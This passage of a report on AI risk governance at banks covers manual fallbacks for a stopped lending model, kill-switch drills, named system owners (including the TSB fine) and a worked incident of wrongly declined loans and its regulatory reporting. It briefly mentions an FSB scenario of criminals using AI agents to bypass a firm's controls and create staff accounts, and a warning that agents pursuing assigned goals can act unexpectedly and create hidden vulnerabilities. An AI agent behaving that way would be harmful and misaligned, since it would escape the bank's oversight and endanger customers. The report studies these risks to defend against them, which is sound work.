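| Simpler model, underwriters and reserve staff | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The simpler model will make more mistakes. If it approves 200 loans a day and 4% default instead of 3%, the lender gets two extra defaults a day, which cost about £10,800. The reserve staff also leave their own work undone, so the lender could not rely on them for months.

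Deciding urgent cases first changes which applicants wait, but not how many. If 15 applicants a day urgently need the money, perhaps to repair a car they drive to work, the underwriters can decide those cases the same day, but they then have time for only 35 of the other 485. The lender can reduce the number waiting by pausing its advertising and warning people about the delay before they apply.

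The lender can also stop the model for only some applications. If the fault affects only the fifth of applicants whose data comes from one credit bureau, the lender can send those 100 cases a day to people and leave the model running for the rest. The other 400 applications still produce their usual 40 referrals, so the backlog grows by 90 a day instead of 450.

Once the model works again, the lender can rescore the backlog of 2,250 applications in minutes. If they follow the usual pattern, the model will approve 1,350, decline 675 and refer 225 to the underwriters. The underwriters have no spare time, but with enough overtime to decide ten extra cases a day, they would finish the referrals in about four and a half weeks. Deciding all 2,250 by hand at that rate would take 225 working days.

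The lender needs a fresh credit record before rescoring an applicant, who may have borrowed elsewhere while waiting. It should also release the decisions in batches and have staff check the first 50 by hand, in case the repair has not worked.

### Keeping people who can do the work

All these figures assume that underwriters can work at their usual speed without the model, but they may have lost the skill or never had it. The lender's underwriters mostly see borderline applicants, and someone who joined after the launch may never have judged an application from the original documents. If each case took 30 minutes instead of 20, the usual team would decide only 33 cases a day. Their decisions might also be worse, which would be harder to notice than the slower pace.

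Regular practice should help. Underwriters would get some from the second reviews suggested earlier, which are done without a score. If each of the ten reserve employees also decided five such cases a month, the practice would take 25 hours a month, or about a sixth of one full-time job. The lender also has to keep their logins and lending authority up to date.

A bank that has automated some of its work may be tempted to cut the staff who would do that work if the system were stopped. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorts incoming calls. It dropped the plan in August after a three-week review, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its first assessment "did not adequately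 consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees stay, move to another role or leave with redundancy pay.

The bank and its staff disagreed about the workload. The bank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union had taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Both accounts could be true if growing demand added more calls than the bot removed.

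Even by the bank's figure, the saving comes to about nine calls a working day for each of the 45 jobs. That seems low for full-time work, though the bot may also have shortened other calls. The bank did not say that the bot had failed, so the case is evidence that a bank can easily misjudge staffing even while its AI is running. Before cutting jobs, a bank should also work out how many people it would need on a day when the bot was off.

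### When the supplier fails

A bank that rents its model may not be able to take all five steps. It cannot return to a version that the supplier has withdrawn. If the supplier's service goes down, the bank has to use its fallback whether or not it is ready.

The FSB's draft recommends exit plans for high-risk uses of AI from outside suppliers. The bank would line up another supplier or be able to continue the service by hand, and would make sure it could move its data. The draft also suggests joint tests with suppliers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Its unnamed sources also expect that banks will have to focus more on their dependence on technology providers.

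A second supplier helps less if it relies on the same infrastructure as the first. Suppose each supplier's service is down 1% of the time. If the outages are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as much. The same cloud outage can also stop the manual process if the underwriters' files are stored there.

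The lender also needs to test the second model and set separate cut-offs for it before an emergency. If the second model gives a score of 6% to applicants whom the first would have scored at 9%, the lender's usual cut-offs of 5% and 10% will send the wrong people to underwriters.

### The cost of stopping too readily

Stopping a system can do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop. Meghji warned that taking AI offline during payments or fraud screening without a fallback "is its own operational incident".

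Suppose a fault would cost *H* pounds an hour if it is real, stopping the system costs *S* pounds an hour, and staff think the fault is real with probability *p*. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pH* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*H*. A refund agent repeating £40 payments ten times a second loses £1.44 million an hour. If stopping it costs £200 an hour in delays and staff time, staff should act even if the chance that the fault is real is only one in 7,000. If a working cap limits the loss to £15,000 an hour, they can wait until the chance is about one in 75.

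The answer is very different for fraud screening. The invented bank's system catches 300 frauds on a normal day. If these average £1,500 each, letting payments through unscreened would cost about £18,750 an hour, and more once criminals noticed. Blocking every payment instead would hold up about 83,000 payments an hour.

Now suppose a fault makes the system wrongly hold an extra 1% of payments, or about 830 an hour. If each one costs £10 in staff time and harm to the customer, the total is £8,300 an hour. Stopping the screening would cost more than the fault, even if staff were certain the fault was real. Returning to an earlier version would be better. But £10 is far too little for someone who misses a rent payment, and at £23 a payment the fault would cost more than stopping the screening. The bank should agree on these figures in advance, because staff will not have time to debate them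 during an incident.

### What a drill would have to show

"A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker. A meeting where managers talk through an imaginary failure can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. It can't reveal whether the switch works or whether ten reserve employees can decide 150 applications in a day. For that, the invented lender and the bank with the refund agent would need live drills, with pass marks set beforehand:

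| What to measure | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|
| Time from a planted fault to the order to stop | 10 minutes, including at night |
| Refunds sent after the order | None |
| Payments that do not match the complaint files after a restart | None that staff have not found and corrected |
| Applications that people decide in a day without the main model | At least 200 |
| Errors on closed cases with known answers | No more than underwriters make with the model |
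| Time to clear the backlog | 10 working days |

The drill has to include the full workload. Sending one application in ten to the manual process for a week would test whether staff can do the work, but not whether they can keep up at full volume. The lender could build up to a full day without its main model, using the simpler one and the reserve staff. If the arithmetic is right, the day should end with no backlog.

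Some drills should come without warning and at inconvenient times, such as a bank holiday, which is when Citigroup made its mistaken share sale. Others should assume that an attacker is involved. The FSB's draft describes a scenario, written for UK financial firms, in which criminals use AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. A bank could use it to test whether staff can still stop an agent when an attacker has the logins that control the switch.

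Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight ran a weekend recovery test. One of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but according to the SEC, it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

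After each failed drill, a bank should look for the same weakness elsewhere. It should not be much reassured by a few successes. Even after ten passes in a row, the chance of failing the next drill could plausibly be as high as one in four.

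## Who answers for the system, and whether naming a person helps

If a drill shows that staff took 40 minutes to stop a system when the pass mark was ten, the next drill will probably show the same delay unless it is somebody's job to fix it. Officials who doubted human checks on single outputs wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process instead. According to Dalhousie University's lecture notes, *Responsible AI by Design*, a firm has a governance process but no accountability if nobody can name one person who answers for a consequential decision, such as whether to release a model or roll it back.

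### What the owner does after launch

At the invented lender, the head of personal loans owns the scoring model and keeps its inventory entry current, including known weaknesses and unfinished repairs. If the marketing team starts using the scores to decide who gets a credit card offer, nobody has tested the model for that use, and the owner should either record the use and have it tested or forbid it.

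The owner also approves changes, agrees limits with the risk function, and receives an alert when the system breaches a limit. For each alert, the owner decides within a set time whether to investigate, restrict the system or leave it alone, and writes down why.

Some faults will remain because repairs take time, and somebody has to accept that risk in writing. Suppose tests show that the model misses income from second jobs and wrongly declines about 20 applicants a month. If their true default risk is 5%, the lender loses about £2,600 a month in profit (20 × £130), and 20 people go without a loan they could have repaid. The repair will take three months. The owner's note should describe the fault and both kinds of harm, and set a temporary measure, such as sending anyone who mentions a second job to an underwriter. It should also have an expiry date so that somebody has to review the exception.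 The owner cannot accept every risk. If most of the 20 were women, the lender might be breaking discrimination law, which the owner has no power to authorise.

People other than the system's owner have separate jobs. The accountable executive answers for all the lending systems and makes sure each owner has enough time and staff. The technical team knows how to repair the model but should not decide alone whether a fault is tolerable for customers. The independent validator can block a release but should not own the model. The supplier's contact passes on information and arranges help, but takes orders from the supplier.

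An owner who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks is at work for 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours. A fault that starts at a random time therefore has only about a one in five chance of starting while the owner is there. The lender's table has to cover the other hours:

| Task | Who answers for it | Deputy | Outside office hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory entry current | System owner | Lending operations manager | Waits |
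| Approve a change to the model or cut-offs | System owner, if the validator agrees | Lending operations manager, for urgent repairs | Waits, unless staff need to return to an earlier version |
| Respond to alerts | System owner | Lending operations manager | Manager on call, within 15 minutes |
| Stop the model | Any manager or engineer on duty | Not needed | The same |
| Restart it | System owner and risk function together | A named deputy for each | Both deputies, or it stays off |
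| Repair software and data feeds | Lead engineer | Second engineer | Engineer on call |
| Test the model independently | Validator | Another validator | Waits |
| Report the supplier's faults and changes | Supplier's named contact | Supplier's support manager | Supplier's 24-hour line |
| Accept remaining risk | System owner up to £10,000 a month, accountable executive above that | Another executive, named in advance | Waits, with the model restricted |

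The deputies need working logins and practice in the role. A deputy who has never handled an alert will probably phone the owner, who may be unreachable.

### What UK law expects of senior managers

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 to make senior people at financial firms more individually accountable, as Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* explains. Regulators approve the most senior managers, and each has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. Every year, firms themselves certify a second group, staff whose work could do significant harm. At the invented lender, the accountable executive would probably be in the first group and the system owner in the second.

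Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' rules (Norton Rose Fulbright, *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case*, 2023). It does not require them to guarantee a good result. They can delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and keep checking the work.

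The lender's model might wrongly decline hundreds of people over six months. An executive who had read the monthly figures, asked why complaints were rising and paid for an investigation could probably show that they had taken reasonable steps, even if the investigation had missed the fault. It would be much harder for an executive who had received the same figures and asked nothing.

### The fine for TSB's chief information officer

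The regime's most useful case for system owners is about an ordinary IT project, not AI. TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, was moving off the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new platform came from SABIS, the IT arm of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

TSB had been clear about who was responsible. The PRA's *Final Notice* to Abarca (2023) records that he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and was the named owner of the risk that the move would make services unstable.

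SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that some incidents in the services TSB had already moved came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. That month the board also received a warning that TSB still did not understand the risks from SABIS's suppliers. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

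On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. It had asked its four most critical suppliers for confirmation only the day before, and three had replied. Nearly all these assurances mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before he told the board that SABIS was prepared. He did so in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board had a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but its papers did not include the letter.

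TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, with practically no way to return to the old platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620.

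The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter, parts of which were statements of "good intention or expectation" rather than reports of finished work. SABIS's contracts with its suppliers met the outsourcing rules, but the PRA considered that insufficient. It did not accept SABIS's membership of the same group as grounds for an exemption. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules deliberately.

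The invented lender's owner might receive a similar letter from a supplier, saying it expects a new version of the scoring model to perform at least as well as the old one. The owner should ask which tests are finished and what they found, then run the new version on the lender's own closed cases before approving it.

### Opinion about accountability, and measured effects

TSB had a named owner for the risk, and the failure still happened. One case cannot show how often naming someone prevents a failure, because regulators issued no enforcement notices about the projects that went well.

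The fine was modest, at about a tenth of Abarca's annual income, and came five years after the event. The PRA started with 15% of his income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled early. Such fines are also rare. Macfarlanes knew of no earlier one for an individual's conduct under the regime, although the FCA and PRA had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. If one serious failure in 20 led to a fine like Abarca's, the manager's expected fine per failure would be about £4,100. Losing a job and a reputation is probably a stronger deterrent, but managers already faced that risk before the regime began in 2016.

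Direct evidence on the regime is mostly opinion. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, a large majority of survey respondents said the regime had improved behaviour. They know their firms well, but they were giving a supervisor their opinion of its own rules. Managers may also sincerely feel more careful and still make the same decisions.

The measured effects of personal accountability come from other settings. *For Richer, for Poorer*, a 2021 paper by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies banks in nineteenth-century New England, where new laws protected some of a married couple's property from the husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. This is good evidence that bankers take fewer risks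 when their own money is at stake. But those bankers had much of their household wealth at stake and understood the loans they were making. A system owner risks less and may not know what the model is getting wrong.

Other experiments tested whether accountability makes people check machines more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. An earlier study by Mosier and colleagues found no such effect when researchers made professional pilots accountable, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more.

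In a 1999 review of the wider research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift towards it, and those who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. An owner who reports only to an executive who wants loan growth is therefore less likely to think critically. Before the owner commits to a proposed cut-off, the lender could have the validator ask how the owner weighed the evidence, as well as how many loans the cut-off would add.

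### Blame without knowledge or power

Naming an owner can also make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". Boards face this danger too. International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026) warns that board members often answer for AI they may not be able to understand.

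Before appointing an owner, the lender can check whether the candidate would have real control. The candidate should be able to explain the model's main weaknesses without reading from a script, stop the model without asking permission, refuse a release, and spend money on repairs. If the proposed owner is the head of personal loans, who has to ask the technology department for every repair and usually waits six months, the lender should either give them a repair budget or appoint someone more senior.

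Written requests also help to place responsibility on the person who has the power to act. Suppose the owner asks for £50,000 to repair the second-job fault and the executive refuses. If the request and the refusal are both on file, the executive has accepted the risk and should answer for it. An owner who had only mentioned the problem in conversation would have little protection.

A model's owner can have the power to restrict it but little incentive to do so. UOB, a Singaporean bank, requires a model to have a clear owner, a business sponsor and performance targets before it goes into production, according to The Asian Banker's *UOB strengthens responsible AI governance for enterprise deployment*. The targets make the model's purpose clear, but an owner whose bonus depends on loan volumes has a reason to delay restricting a model that approves too many people. The lender could base part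 of the bonus on how promptly the owner handles alerts, or let the risk function restrict the model over the owner's objection.

### Hundreds of systems under one executive

An executive who answers for 300 AI systems and spends two hours a week on them has about 100 hours a year, or 20 minutes per system. That is too little time to supervise a credit model. If the executive instead spends six hours on each of the ten most material systems and half an hour on each of the next 40, 20 hours remain for the other 250, or about five minutes each.

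Five minutes can be enough if the executive uses them to check that the system has a capable owner and no overdue repairs. The executive then answers for how the bank rates and delegates its systems, while the owners answer for what the systems do. Because the bank will rate some systems wrongly, some of the 20 hours should go to a random sample of the low-rated ones.

In March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released a toolkit with some examples of how firms organise this work. It came from Project MindForge, in which 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked on AI risk. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for the staff who do the work, and case studies from DBS, the Swiss bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

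DBS assesses each use of AI for materiality and tracks every model in one central repository, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. An executive with 300 systems could use such a repository to find those with no owner or with overdue repairs. DBS also introduced CodeBuddy, a coding assistant for its programmers, in phases and with human oversight. Yeo reports no figures on whether these arrangements made failures rarer or shorter, so the cases are useful examples to copy but weak evidence that the arrangements work.

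According to the law firm Linklaters, the executive handbook covers 17 considerations, starting with defining who oversees AI, including the board and senior management. Under the handbook, firms should also record changes to each AI use so that they can trace and review them. Rajah & Tann Asia notes that the toolkit came out while MAS was still reviewing comments on its draft guidelines. A firm using the toolkit should therefore check it against the final guidelines from October.

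Some systems have too many possible owners. The FSB's draft describes banks that reuse one AI agent for several purposes and track the risks of both the agent itself and each use. Suppose the invented bank's refund agent also starts waiving overdraft charges for another department. Each department should own its use of the agent, and one person should own the agent itself. That person would have to tell both departments before changing it, because a repair that improves refunds could break the waivers.

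### What the supplier controls

The owner of a bought system is accountable for a model that the supplier may not fully disclose. The FSB calls these problems "accountability gaps" and "information gaps". *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a summary by Freas, Werry and Simon for the law firm Skadden, describes the owner's accountability as legal. A lender therefore cannot satisfy a wrongly declined applicant by blaming its supplier.

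The owner can get some of the missing information through the contract. The invented lender might ask for these terms:

| Right | What the lender asks for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The inputs, score and model version for every decision, within one working day | The log may not explain why the model gave that score |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice with test results, and the old version kept available for 90 days | The supplier may think a change too small to mention |
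| Testing | A trial of each new version on the lender's closed cases | The cases may not contain the new fault |
| Help in incidents | An engineer on the phone within 30 minutes, at any hour | The engineer may not know the cause |
| Other suppliers | Names of the critical ones, and their latest test results | They may rely on further suppliers |
| Compensation | Up to £1 million for losses the supplier causes | A year of undetected extra defaults could cost £2.3 million, as in the earlier example |

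A large supplier may refuse a small lender most of this. The FSB's draft recommends "compensating controls" where a bank cannot get enough information. The bank could run more tests before launch, use the product only for low-risk work at first, or have people watch it more closely. If none of these lowers the risk enough, the draft suggests the bank may decide not to use the product.

Some large banks ask suppliers for a standard disclosure called an "AI card" and check release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. An owner who skips those notes could miss an update that lets a document reader recommend loan decisions. A supplier may also have a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit of how it manages AI. The certificate offers some reassurance about the supplier's procedures, but it does not show that the model scores the lender's applicants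 correctly. The FSB also cautions that such disclosures and certificates are generally not designed for financial firms.

The TSB case is a warning against having contract rights and not using them. Every quarter, the lender's owner could request the logs for 20 random decisions and check whether they arrive within a day. The owner could also phone the incident line one Sunday night. A supplier that takes three days to send 20 logs in a quiet week will probably be slower when several banks are asking at once.

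### Testing whether named owners help

A large bank could test whether naming owners helps by introducing them in stages and randomly assigning systems of similar materiality to three groups. In the first group, a committee would answer for each system. In the second, each system would have a named owner with no new powers. In the third, the named owner would also have scheduled time for the work, a trained deputy and the authority to stop the system. If the third group did better than the first but the second did not, the benefit would come from the added authority and support rather than from naming an owner.

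Testers would then plant one harmless fault in a copy of each system and count how often somebody took suitable action within a day. The trial would need about 80 systems in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%. Few banks have 240 comparable systems, so several banks would have to take part. As in the trial of underwriters, nobody should work in more than one group.

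The planted faults would also help the bank detect concealment. Owners who fear blame may report fewer problems, and the lower count looks like success in a monthly report. If named owners report half as many real incidents as the committees but deal with no more of the planted faults, the bank should suspect that they are not reporting some incidents.

Researchers could study the UK regime in a similar way because it took effect in stages. It covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019, so during 2019 insurers were under the regime while many investment firms were not. They could compare how each group's record changed from earlier years, using outcomes that firms do not report about themselves, such as complaints upheld by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms. Finding no difference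 would not prove that the regime had failed, because one year is a short time for habits to change and many firms will have prepared early.

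## How AI incidents are handled and reported

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse harms, or could have harmed, customers, the bank or markets. Banks already have procedures for outages and cyberattacks, but these usually start when something visibly breaks. Glitches at US banks this autumn were visible enough that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed them on real-time AI security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A lending model that wrongly declines people may not trigger these procedures, because the website still works and decisions still arrive in seconds.

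An agent can cause an incident while doing what the bank asked. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing an assigned goal can act unexpectedly and create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time and can compound while the agent keeps working.

Staff also may not know when a model's decisions went wrong, whereas an outage has a known start time. If the bank has stored 90 days of applications and the fault has been continuous since it began, staff can find the first bad day in about seven tests by checking the middle of the remaining days each time and ruling out half of those left. If even the oldest day is bad, they have to assume the fault harmed earlier customers too.

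Some faults are also hard to reproduce. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer about early-repayment charges in one conversation out of 50. If staff repeat the question ten times, there is an 82% chance that every answer will be right, in which case they may conclude that the customer misunderstood and close the case. They would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

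### Assigning severity and taking charge

The response begins when somebody who notices a problem can report it without first proving that the AI caused it. A complaints handler, an underwriter and a monitoring alert should all lead to the same incident desk, because each may have only one piece of the pattern. The desk then assigns a severity level, which determines who takes charge. The invented lender might use this scale:

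| Level | Example triggers (invented) | Who decides the response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One wrong decision, with no sign of a pattern | System owner | Within a week |
| 2 | A pattern affecting up to 50 people, or a broken limit with no known harm | System owner, who tells the risk function | The same day |
| 3 | More than 50 people harmed, possible discrimination, or a pattern of unknown size | Accountable executive | Within an hour |
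| 4 | More than 1,000 people harmed, or likely losses above £1 million | Chief executive, who tells the board | Within 15 minutes |

A pattern of unknown size starts at level 3 because staff rarely know the number of victims on the first morning. If they had to count 50 victims before calling the executive, it could take all day. Anyone working on the incident may raise the level, but only the risk function may lower it. Any manager or engineer on duty can order an emergency stop without waiting for these steps.

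One person should lead the response and record each decision, with the time and the reason. The system owner knows the model best but may have approved the change that caused the problem, so at level 3 and above the lender has someone from outside the owner's team investigate the cause.

### Preserving the evidence

Staff should copy the evidence before they repair anything, provided that they have already stopped the harm or can copy it within minutes. Returning to an earlier version of a model can erase the settings that produced the fault. The lender would need:

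- the exact version of the model, its cut-offs and any recent changes
- the data as it arrived from outside, before the lender's software converted it
- the score, the decision and the reasons sent to each customer
- overrides and the underwriters' notes
- for generative AI, the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved and the settings that control how much its answers vary
- for an agent, every tool it used and every approval it received
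- the supplier's notices and release notes.

The raw data is the easiest item to overlook. If the lender keeps only the converted income figure, it may never find out whether the credit bureau sent a wrong number or its own software misread a correct one. Staff also have to suspend automatic deletion at both the bank and the supplier. A chatbot supplier that deletes prompts after 30 days could destroy the only record of a conversation before the two companies agree on who should investigate.

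These files contain a lot of personal information, so the lender should restrict who can open them and set a date for deleting them. It should also record who has opened or copied them, in case a customer or a court later asks whether anyone altered them.

### Nine days of wrong declines

Suppose the invented lender is a bank that receives 500 applications each working day, 30 of them from people paid weekly. One Monday, its credit bureau starts putting weekly instead of monthly income in the income field for people paid weekly, with a "W" in a new field beside it. The lender's software ignores the new field, so someone who earns £600 a week, or £2,600 a month, appears to earn £600 a month.

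That income is believable for a part-time worker, so it passes the data checks, and the model declines all 30 affected people each day. With correct incomes, it would have approved 18, declined nine and referred three. Total declines rise from about 150 a day to 171, which is below the daily alert threshold of 200. The lender's random sample of automatic decisions includes about two of the affected cases, but the reviewers see the same wrong income that the model used.

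By the Wednesday of the following week, the fault has run for nine days, seven of them working days. The response might then go like this:

| Time | What staff do | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A complaints handler reads a letter from a hospital porter whose decline mentions an income of £600 a month. The porter earns that in a week. The handler searches the complaints file and finds five similar cases. | Whether the porter and the others made a mistake on the form |
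| 09:40 | The handler calls the incident desk, which assigns level 3 and phones the accountable executive. | How many people the fault affects |
| 10:00 | The executive pauses all automatic decisions. | Whether the fault also causes wrong approvals |
| 10:20 | An engineer copies the evidence and suspends log deletion. | Which system is at fault |
| 11:30 | Engineers compare the bureau's raw files with payslips and find the new field. | Whether the bureau changed anything else |
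| 12:30 | Analysts find 210 weekly-paid applicants since the change, all declined. | How many have borrowed elsewhere |
| 13:00 | Staff check 50 monthly-paid cases and find no errors. The model restarts for those applicants, and underwriters take the weekly-paid ones. | Whether rarer faults remain |
| 14:00 | The executive keeps the incident at level 3, and the compliance team decides which authorities to notify. | Whether the fault hit some ethnic groups or one sex harder |
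| 16:30 | Staff start phoning applicants, beginning with those who had said they needed the money urgently. | What the declines cost them |

The pause at 10:00 is a broad measure that leaves nearly 190 applications waiting by 13:00. It is still reasonable, because the lender can clear that queue in minutes once the model restarts but could not easily recover a loan it had wrongly paid out. Sending the weekly-paid applicants to underwriters is harder to sustain, because 30 extra cases a day at 20 minutes each take ten hours of underwriters' time.

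On Thursday, an engineer writes a fix that multiplies weekly income by four. In a test on the 210 affected applications, the decisions look sensible again, but a check against payslips shows that the fix puts the porter's monthly income at £2,400 instead of £2,600. The multiplier should be 52/12, because a month is longer than four weeks. The fix would have left every weekly-paid applicant's income about 8% too low, and probably no complaint would have revealed the error.

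The corrected version goes live the following Monday. For two weeks, an underwriter checks every declined application from a weekly-paid applicant before the letter goes out. With the repair working, that is about nine cases a day.

The fault occurred partly because the bureau changed a field and partly because its notice of the change, sent a month earlier, went to an employee who had since left. The lender moves such notices to a shared mailbox and has two people confirm that they have read each one. It also adds a weekly count of declines. In the seven working days of the fault, the model declined about 1,197 people instead of the usual 1,050, a gap of more than five standard deviations, although most single days looked unremarkable. Each of these changes needs an owner and a due date, or it will probably not be made before another field changes.

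### Putting customers right

When the 210 applications are rescored with the correct incomes, the model approves 126, refers 21 and still declines 63. The lender should write to all the applicants, because even the 63 who would still have been declined may have received a false reason and spent weeks trying to correct a problem they did not have.

Some of the other 147 will have borrowed elsewhere since and may not be able to afford a second loan, so the lender should not simply send them the money. It can offer the 126 a loan on the original terms after a quick check for new debts, have an underwriter decide the 21 cases, and ask the bureau to remove the original search from their credit records. It should act without waiting for complaints, because only six people complained and compensating only them would miss at least 141 of the 147.

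An apology and a new offer do little for someone who has already taken a more expensive loan. Borrowing £8,000 for three years at 20% interest instead of 12% costs about £1,140 more. If 40 of the 126 took such a loan, reimbursing the difference would cost the lender about £45,600. Paying all 147 people £50 for the trouble would add £7,350, and lost profit on the 40 loans would add about £9,500. The total would be roughly £62,000, excluding staff time.

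Other losses are harder to price. An applicant who could not repair a car may have lost a job as a result, and the lender will only find out by asking. The letter should invite people to describe any further losses. It should also name someone who can approve payment for them.

### Which authorities would hear about it

Bankers in Wolters Kluwer's survey most often named reporting as their weakest area, partly because most reporting rules concern disrupted services or damaged data. Whether harm to customers is reportable can therefore depend on its cause. The last column below covers a hypothetical case in which the bureau's data was correct, but retraining had led the lender's model to wrongly treat weekly pay as a sign of risk.

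| Rule | Deadline for the first report | The changed income field | The badly retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Probably, if it counts as an ICT incident | Probably not |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware, in most cases | Only if it breached fundamental-rights law | The same |
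| US: 36-hour rule | 36 hours after deciding that the incident qualifies | Probably not | No |
| UK: general duty to notify | Immediately | Probably | Probably |
| Singapore: technology risk notice | 1 hour after discovery | Probably not | Probably not |

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks since 17 January 2025. It covers incidents in information and communication technology (ICT) that compromise the security of a bank's systems and harm its data or services. Security here includes keeping data accurate, so a misread income field arguably qualifies. A bank could reply that the bureau changed the field intentionally, so nobody tampered with anything.

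The bank next decides whether the incident is major, using the tests in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). A major incident must affect critical services. This condition became mandatory while the EU's financial supervisors were drafting the rules, according to a summary of ESMA's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024). The incident must also meet at least two of six other criteria, unless someone has maliciously broken into the bank's systems.

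The invented incident affects too few customers to meet the client threshold, which is more than 10% of the clients using the service or more than 100,000 people. Under the rules, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, clients who were "adversely impacted" count as well as those who could not use the service, but 147 of 3,500 applicants is only about 4%. The cost of €62,000 (taking the lender's figures as euros) is also below the €100,000 threshold.

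The incident does meet the duration criterion of more than 24 hours. It probably also meets the reputation criterion, because repeated complaints from different clients are enough. Meeting both would make it a major incident. If the bank classified it as major at 14:00 on the Wednesday, its first report would be due by 18:00. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a second report within 72 hours of the first and a final report within a month of the second.

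The complaints therefore both reveal the fault and help to make it reportable. If an analyst had found the same fault on day eight, before anyone complained, it might have met only the duration test, leaving the bank with nothing to report. The retrained model would probably fall outside DORA altogether, because its data would be accurate and its software would run as the lender intended.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, including credit scoring systems, to report any "serious incident" the AI causes. A lender that built its own model is the provider. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other laws, which probably include banks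 under DORA, must report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

An unfair refusal of a loan is not automatically such a breach. It could be one if most weekly-paid applicants came from one ethnic group, since EU law forbids indirect racial discrimination in access to services. Someone could also argue that scoring people on false incomes broke their data protection rights. The lender has 15 days to decide, which is enough time to analyse 210 cases if it has the ethnicity data it needs and may lawfully use it.

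Under the Act as passed, Article 73 and the oversight duties applied from 2 August 2026. If the proposed postponement for credit scoring is in force, a lender has nothing to report under Article 73 until the postponement ends.

US banks have had to comply with the 36-hour rule since 1 May 2022. It covers a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted or degraded a bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to. One test is whether the bank can still serve a "material portion" of its customers. An incident that affects 4% of applicants for one product probably doesn't qualify under that test. The 36 hours start when the bank decides that the incident qualifies, so there is no deadline if the bank never makes that decision.

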